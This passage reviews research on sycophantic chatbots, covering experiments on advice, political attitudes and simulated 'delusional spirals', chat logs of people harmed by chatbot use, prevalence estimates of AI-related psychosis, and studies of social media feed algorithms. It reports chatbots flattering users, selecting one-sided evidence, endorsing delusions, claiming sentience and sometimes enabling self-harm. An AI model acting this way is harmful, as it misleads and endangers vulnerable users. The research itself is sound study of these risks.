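People also liked the endorsing chatbot more. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the letter to *Science*, Meng warned that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without saying which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say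 it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Political opinions

Political opinions are a harder test than a remembered quarrel, since most people have heard the arguments about gun control or abortion many times. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026).

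In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with a chatbot told to question them, and a third with GPT-4o as it normally behaves. The control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

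Iyer found that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points and also lowered certainty. The study's control group makes it possible to separate the effects of agreement and disagreement, which Cheng and colleagues' figures do not allow. Each accounts for about half of the difference in extremity between the two chatbots. Ordinary GPT-4o, with no instructions to agree or disagree, did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

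These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation about issues on which people already had opinions. Less extreme attitudes aren't necessarily better, since someone who strongly supports a well-founded policy doesn't benefit from becoming lukewarm about it. The rise in certainty is more worrying, because participants had mostly heard their own side again and had little new reason to be more certain.

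After talking to a validating chatbot, participants were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so users are unlikely to notice the slant and correct for it on these topics.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. People had more extreme attitudes after receiving supporting facts than after receiving challenging ones. When the chatbots gave no facts, there was no such difference, though validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits with the study by Cheng and colleagues, in which a neutral tone did not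 help. People seem to enjoy the praise but change their opinions because of the one-sided selection of facts.

### When AI advice moves people away from their first inclination

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice across a much wider range of decisions. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had already assembled. Using an existing set meant that they couldn't select decisions that would produce a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how many dull counting tasks to do for 25 cents each and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Other decisions had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill.

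For each decision, the experiment had three steps:

1. The participant read about the decision and indicated which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a lot or a little.
2. Chance assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot with instructions to make them feel confident in their inclination. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and the suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning.
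3. The participant made a final decision, in most cases with real money at stake.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's inclination, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. If people had taken this at face value, those who leaned towards a high number should have gone higher and those who leaned towards a low number lower. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between these two groups and how the chatbot changed it:

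Change in gap = change among people leaning high − change among people leaning low

People leaning high ended up 0.113 SD lower with the ordinary chatbot than without one, and people leaning low ended up 0.103 SD higher. The change in the gap is therefore −0.113 − 0.103, or about −0.22 SD. This removes around a fifth of the original gap:

| Condition | Arguments favouring the user's inclination | Gap between the two groups |
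|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | none given | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The more sycophantic chatbot undid nearly all of this narrowing, but it did not push the groups further apart than having no chatbot. Extra sycophancy thus had the effect that critics fear, but the only harm detected was the loss of a benefit of AI advice.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a similarly significant increase. With 30 tasks and such a loose threshold, chance alone would probably produce one or two results like this. Conlon and Schwardmann had also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further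 apart.

Narrower gaps don't always mean better decisions. Two people who send different amounts to a stranger may both be acting on their own values, and they have no particular reason to agree on an amount. But where a correct answer existed, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, by 0.12 SD. Participants also became more confident in their final decisions, including those without a correct answer. AI advice made people surer, as people worried about validation would expect, but not of their initial inclinations.

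People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial inclinations than less frequent users did. This counts against the idea that regular users are easier to mislead, but using a chatbot every week is very different from talking to one for two hours a day. People who are good at getting useful advice from AI may also use it more often.

Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than the ordinary one. In the other experiments, people preferred an agreeable chatbot to a critical or neutral one. Together, these findings suggest that people like agreement up to about the level that chatbots already provide, and that companies have little to gain from making them more agreeable.

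### How both results can be true

The studies seem to conflict largely because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people stayed closer to their initial inclinations, an effect in the same direction as the one Cheng and colleagues found. Rathje and colleagues found no significant increase in how extreme people's views were when they used an ordinary chatbot. All three sets of results are consistent with the view that more agreement makes people stick to their views more, and that ordinary chatbots also supply information that can counter this effect.

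In the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, that information was often useful. Someone inclined to do only a few counting tasks could learn that the hourly pay was good, while someone inclined to do many could learn that the work was tedious. The chatbot gave each person more support than opposition, but it also raised opposing points they might have missed. People moved further from their initial inclinations when the chatbot gave more objective facts. Longer conversations did not have this effect, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the change.

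People can also allow for flattery if they know how common it is. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that their business plan is good, and the chatbot praises 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. If the user knows these rates, praise should raise their estimate to 60% and criticism should lower it to 20%. Praise arrives three times out of four, so across many users the average estimate stays at 50%. If the user instead underestimates the flattery and believes that the chatbot praises only 30% of bad plans, praise raises the estimate to 75%, criticism lowers it to 12.5%, and the average rises to about 59%.

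Conlon and Schwardmann use a similar argument to explain why sycophancy did so little damage in their experiment. Their participants may have been used to chatbots such as ChatGPT and discounted the usual amount of support. The more sycophantic version would then have misled them because it was more supportive than they expected. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the other studies, in which many people described agreeable chatbots as objective or unbiased. People may be better at discounting encouragement about a tax calculation than approval of how they treated their brother.

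The type of decision probably matters for other reasons too. In a quarrel, the chatbot hears only one side and cannot look up the other, so it has less information to offer. People also have more reason to want a particular answer, because their self-image is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks were decisions such as whether to share money with an anonymous stranger. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflict.

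Cheng and colleagues also chose imagined conflicts in which GPT-4o had contradicted the community's verdict. That is a sensible way to study what happens when a chatbot wrongly takes someone's side, but it can't show how often its advice is wrong overall. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the better guide to the average effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about a practical decision, while Cheng and colleagues' experiments are more informative about what a user loses when a chatbot defends them but an honest adviser would have objected.

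### Advice over days and weeks

Heavy use involves hundreds of conversations, so a study of just one is weak evidence about its effects. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship or what to do about neglected sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise, so that uncritical support could do real harm.

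Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. They were also no less intellectually humble and did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person. This last result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after a single political conversation. Participants did report stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice.

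The clearer change was in where people wanted to go for advice. Most still preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to consult the sycophantic chatbot as the people close to them. The main reason seems to have been that they felt understood, a feeling that grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

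People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that readily understands people raises the standard by which they judge friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

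The differences are small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirmation. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the difference in satisfaction would grow over a year of daily conversations or disappear as the novelty wears off.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They were studying personalisation and did not vary sycophancy. One version of the chatbot knew nothing about the user, another remembered earlier conversations and a third had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire. With all three versions, participants became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice each day and felt closer to it. Memory did not increase that closeness.

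With the first two versions, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. With the questionnaire version, their comfort with friends and experts did not change. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a large file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a human adviser. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and five days of thinking about strained relationships might make anyone more hesitant to take problems to a friend. The difference between versions could also have arisen for reasons other than how human each one seemed.

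## How can repeated agreement lead someone away from reality, and how often does it?

Repeated agreement can lead someone away from reality if they treat each reply as new evidence. Even a person who reasons flawlessly could become confident in a false belief this way. Severe cases appear to be rare, and researchers have not established how often a chatbot causes them rather than worsening an existing illness.

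### Five agreements

Imagine a user who is 50% sure that a colleague is stealing their ideas, and who keeps asking a chatbot about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, works with odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

The user starts at odds of 1 to 1. If they think the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the suspicion is true, each agreement doubles the odds:

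| Agreements so far | Odds | Belief that the colleague is stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

If the chatbot agrees with everything, it is as likely to agree when the suspicion is false as when it is true. The fraction is then 1, so the user should still consider the suspicion 50% likely after five agreements, or after fifty. A user who grows more confident is doing the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assuming that the chatbot is more likely to agree when the suspicion is true.

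A chatbot that is sometimes informative can cause a similar error. It has only the user's account, so its later replies may add no evidence beyond the first. If a user starts at 50% confidence, the first agreement justifies doubling the odds, and the next four only restate it, the user's confidence should stop at 67%.

### True examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also mislead by offering true evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a classic puzzle. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the hidden rule, which in this version is that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as that the numbers go up by two.

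If the chatbot looks for examples that fit this guess, it might offer 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both obey the hidden rule. Only about one in 2,600 sequences of three even numbers up to 100 goes up by two each time, so a player who thinks the examples are random has strong reason to prefer the narrow guess and becomes surer of it with each one. But the chatbot picked the examples to fit the guess, so they are no evidence for it.

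Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot doesn't bring users closer to the truth on average. Suppose 1,000 users each think idea A is 70% likely and idea B 30%. If they voice the ideas in those proportions, 700 mention A and 300 mention B. The chatbot supplies examples that fit whichever idea it hears, so the first group tends to become surer of A and the second surer of B. The average belief in A stays at 70%, whichever idea is true. Random examples would gradually lead all 1,000 towards the right answer. The proof assumes that users mistake the chosen examples for random ones, but not that they are vain or biased.

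The researchers then had 557 people play three rounds of the puzzle with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. After each sequence, players stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Different players got different versions of the chatbot:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
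| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing (unmodified GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as players with the unmodified chatbot. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they generally knew they hadn't solved it. Players with the unmodified chatbot became slightly more confident.

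In a fifth version, the chatbot was told to validate players enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. The discovery rate was 11.8%, no worse than with the unmodified chatbot, so praise doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made political views more extreme while mere agreement did not.

The fivefold gap is large, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison in advance. They had planned to compare sequences that fit a person's guess with sequences that contradicted it. The difference in discovery rates between those groups (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance, although the difference in confidence was clear. The puzzle also favors their argument, because the natural guess is a special case of the true rule, so examples that fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. By contrast, someone who wrongly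 believes that a certain bus always comes on time will eventually find it late.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. "Delusional spiralling" is their term for becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over many exchanges with a chatbot. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning one who applies Bayes' rule without error. The user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulation, the right answer is that they are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds, with four steps in each:

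1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which could be news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. In some rounds it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, inventing evidence if necessary. In the others it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
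4. The user updates their belief, taking the report as honest and randomly chosen.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 60/40, or 1.5. A user who has heard 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one is over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. The danger comes from feedback, because a few misleading reports make the user more likely to voice the false opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot then supplies more support for it.

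The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled, because the chatbot's reports no longer depended on the truth and the user's early opinions determined the outcome. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, ignoring the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level, so sycophancy did harm beyond that of false evidence alone.

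Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still select which true statements to present. For example, if one headline reported a reassuring vaccine study and another reported a child's severe allergic reaction, it would tell a worried user about the allergic reaction.

The other remedy was to warn users how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. Warned users estimated from the conversation how often the replies were sycophantic, and they spiralled much less. They still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but at higher levels they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Combining the remedies did not solve the problem either. A chatbot that only selected which truths to present was more dangerous to warned users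 than one that also invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

Someone who knows how a chatbot misleads people can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result about a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing which evidence to gather and present, even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses. The judge can't ignore the evidence, because some of it is informative.

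The simulation shows that sycophancy could cause spirals even when the user reasons correctly, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues chose settings that seemed plausible, and the rates depend on them. For example, users are less likely to spiral if they begin with more confidence in the truth, and few people start out 50% sure that they have overturned modern physics. The simulated user also has no other source of information for 100 rounds, whereas a real user can ask a doctor, mention the idea to a friend or lose interest.

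The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, so enough good evidence would correct its false belief, whereas a clinical delusion is fixed and does not yield to contrary evidence. The model therefore explains confident mistakes better than it explains psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. Even spiralling into confident mistakes is evidently not the usual outcome, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no rise in certainty over three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot.

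### What chatbots told people with delusions

Some people do go through something like the simulated spiral. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, nearly a third of them from one person. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model whose update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

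The 19 users are not typical. Some answered a survey seeking people with experience of chatbot harm, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists referred some whose stories they had covered. The researchers also left out chat logs that showed no sign of delusions, so readers can't use the study to estimate how common delusions are.

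One participant discussed physics with a chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

A language model labelled the messages, with these results for the chatbots' side:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages |
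|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% |
| Dismissed evidence against the user's view | 3% |

Users endorsed delusions in about 15% of their messages, half the chatbots' rate. If the chatbots wrote longer messages, that could explain part of the gap, because a longer message has more room for a delusional statement. The labels are also imperfect. In a small check, human readers confirmed nine of the twelve messages that the language model had flagged as endorsing a delusion, and found two more among eight it had not flagged.

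The endorsement of delusions is alarming regardless of how chatbots respond to ordinary users, but the 65% is harder to interpret because Moore and colleagues had no logs from ordinary users. A chatbot may well be just as encouraging to them. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. This could mean that romance kept people talking or that people who were already absorbed became romantic.

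The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. That 10% is only about seven cases, from a handful of people, but a single such reply could be fatal.

### How many people are affected

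Three sources give figures, but each counted something different. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show signs of distress. At Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). The most recent figures come from a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). Lee (2026) gives the detailed counts in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?").

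| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that a distortion had occurred | 0.048% |
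| Lee | Mental health patients whose chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms | 0.013% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* that 0.07% of them is roughly 560,000 people. This figure includes anyone who mentioned their symptoms to ChatGPT, and among 800 million people, many will be psychotic or manic (in a state of abnormally high energy and mood) for other reasons, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill.

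The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 5,000, those false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the 0.07%. The system also misses people who never type anything suspicious. OpenAI's measure of emotional attachment has the same weaknesses. It relies on signs that someone is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being, and these are harder to recognise than a claim that aircraft are stealing one's thoughts. The figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the models.

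Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, so their percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Their "severe" category includes confirming delusions but also fabricating information, which may have nothing to do with mental illness. Some of their examples still resemble what Moore and colleagues saw. Chatbots answered users' claims of surveillance and conspiracy with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Chatbots most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts, so making them more accurate would only partly help.

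The researchers counted a distortion as having occurred when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They think 0.048% is probably a minimum, because many people would never return to report what they had done. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with such potential more favorably than average.

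The Vanderbilt figure is the only one based on clinical records. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI, then read the notes of those with a psychosis diagnosis. They concluded that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients. This is probably too low, since doctors who don't ask about chatbot use may never learn of it. The percentage is also small because most people in mental health care don't have psychosis, and few used chatbots in the first months of the period. Among patients with psychosis who use chatbots heavily, the share could be many times higher.

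### Do chatbots cause these episodes?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis. People who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis point out that patients have long built their delusions around new technology. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Radio and television later supplied new material for delusions, but did not necessarily cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. On this view, people who are becoming psychotic today talk to chatbots because doing so is now common.

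Some case reports fit this account. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had been diagnosed and treated for six weeks before his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several factors in a patient's deterioration and not the main cause.

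Other cases are harder to explain as an existing illness. Chandra and colleagues recount the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The ketamine complicates the case because it can itself cause psychotic symptoms, but the chatbot, unlike a television, could advise him to take more of it.

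Chatbots' ability to answer back is the main reason to suspect that they differ from earlier technology. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the user shapes the chatbot's replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs, so a delusion develops through the conversation. They also note that reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations or signs of disordered thinking. This pattern may point to a distinct condition, or it may only mean that journalists and doctors notice a chatbot's role when a patient has a striking belief.

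In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this mutual influence in the same 19 people's logs. They found that a chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion helped predict what the user said next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, and by far more than chance would explain. This should not happen if the chatbots were merely echoing their users. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

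The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. Its previous endorsements roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, whereas its influence on the user raised the user's odds of doing so by about half. A chatbot that has called a user a prophet tends to stay consistent with that, even if the user's latest message is ordinary. Sycophancy may therefore start a spiral, which the chatbot's consistency then keeps going.

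These results still don't prove that the chatbot's replies made users more delusional. A sleepless night could make both a user's messages and the chatbot's replies more delusional for hours, even if the replies had no effect on the user. The logs also don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote. An experiment comparing chatbots that agree with delusions and chatbots that challenge them would have to involve people at risk of psychosis, which would be unethical. Even a chatbot that contradicted every delusion might not help much, because contradiction often fails in therapy too.

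Reports of harm from chatbots also leave the question open. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of them, and 50 of those described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Among people reporting their own case, 55% had a previous mental illness. The overall share of 32% is misleading because about half the accounts came from relatives, friends and others, whose questionnaire had no question about diagnoses.

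Many of the harms in these accounts began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations, so these changes are a possible cause. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and the support group began collecting reports in August, when people would have remembered recent events best.

The Vanderbilt researchers tried to sort the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified distorted beliefs the patient already held in 18 cases, and that it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had none in only three. These judgements were based on medical notes, which can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Still,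 the cases suggest that chatbots more often amplify existing beliefs than create an illness from nothing. Saying that a chatbot amplified a belief is also a causal claim, and the effect is serious if it turns a passing suspicion into a conviction or keeps someone from accepting treatment.

The same records suggest that people in a first episode of psychosis may be most at risk. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode, compared with three of 17 psychosis patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. Beliefs may be easier to reinforce while they are still forming, and someone who has been through an episode before may recognise the signs. But doctors ask more questions about a first episode than about later ones, so they may simply have been more likely to hear about the chatbot.

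## What do algorithmic feeds do to beliefs and well-being?

Algorithmic feeds show most people more content they agree with than content they disagree with, but showing them less of it has not measurably changed their political views. Switching on X's algorithm, however, made some users' opinions slightly more conservative, and moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the other party. People who gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks felt a little better, though they spent most of the freed time on other apps.

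Critics of feeds usually make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that feeds mostly show people what they agree with, that this content changes people's views, and that using feeds makes people unhappier or keeps them from their friends.

### How much of a feed is agreeable

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The researchers used Facebook's estimates of each person's political leaning to sort friends, pages and groups into like-minded, opposing and in-between sources. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and the share was almost the same among daily users (21.1%).

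Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%. A typical "like-minded" post might be a barbecue photo from a cousin who votes the same way.

These shares also don't show what the algorithm contributed, because people choose their own friends. Researchers can isolate the algorithm's effect by comparing its selection with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for hundreds of X users in 2023. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and barely changed the share of liberal ones. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 9.3% were conservative with the algorithm and 5.4% without it. The algorithm therefore showed Democrats somewhat more opposing views, but it also showed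 users in both camps more posts by activists on their own side.

YouTube faced a stronger accusation, that its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of a study of the system, who said that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analysed transcripts of recommended political videos and found that YouTube recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so neither finding rules out that the earlier version led people to more extreme videos.

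### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on consenting users. In one, Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they ranked content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Such content made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

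The treatment mostly replaced politically agreeable content with content from neutral sources, and added only a little from the other side. It was therefore a better test of reducing agreement than of increasing exposure to opposing views. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is precise by most standards. However, most of the later experiments that found effects of feeds on attitudes found smaller ones, which this trial could have missed.

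A second experiment gave users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

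Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's algorithmic feed was unusual during the experiment, when Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published study, which did not mention these changes, reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower in the months after election day.

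By a rough calculation, if Meta's changes caused the whole 24% drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% without them. The changes seem to have affected only a little over half of the experiment, which would put the gap nearer 32%. Both figures are uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the election itself may have changed how much of it people posted. Even so, the algorithm probably did reduce exposure to such content, but by less than the original study implied.

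The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also weakens the finding on attitudes. If the control group saw an unusually mild feed, the experiment could have missed harm the normal algorithm causes. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has cited the 2020 studies as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. The studies are weak support for that claim because they changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms, in many cases for years.

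### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether it matters which feed people start from. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, of whom about a quarter were on the chronological feed, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest stayed as they were. The table shows how people who switched differed from those who stayed:

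| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | no significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | no significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | no significant change |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | no significant change | no significant change |
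| Well-being | no significant change | no significant change |

In the raw figures, 25% of people who switched the algorithm on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite shift, even though that comparison involved three times as many people and would have detected a change of the same size.

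Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Those who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched the algorithm on. Long-standing users of the algorithm presumably already followed such accounts, and kept following them when they switched it off. This would also explain why the 2020 chronological-feed experiment found no effect on attitudes.

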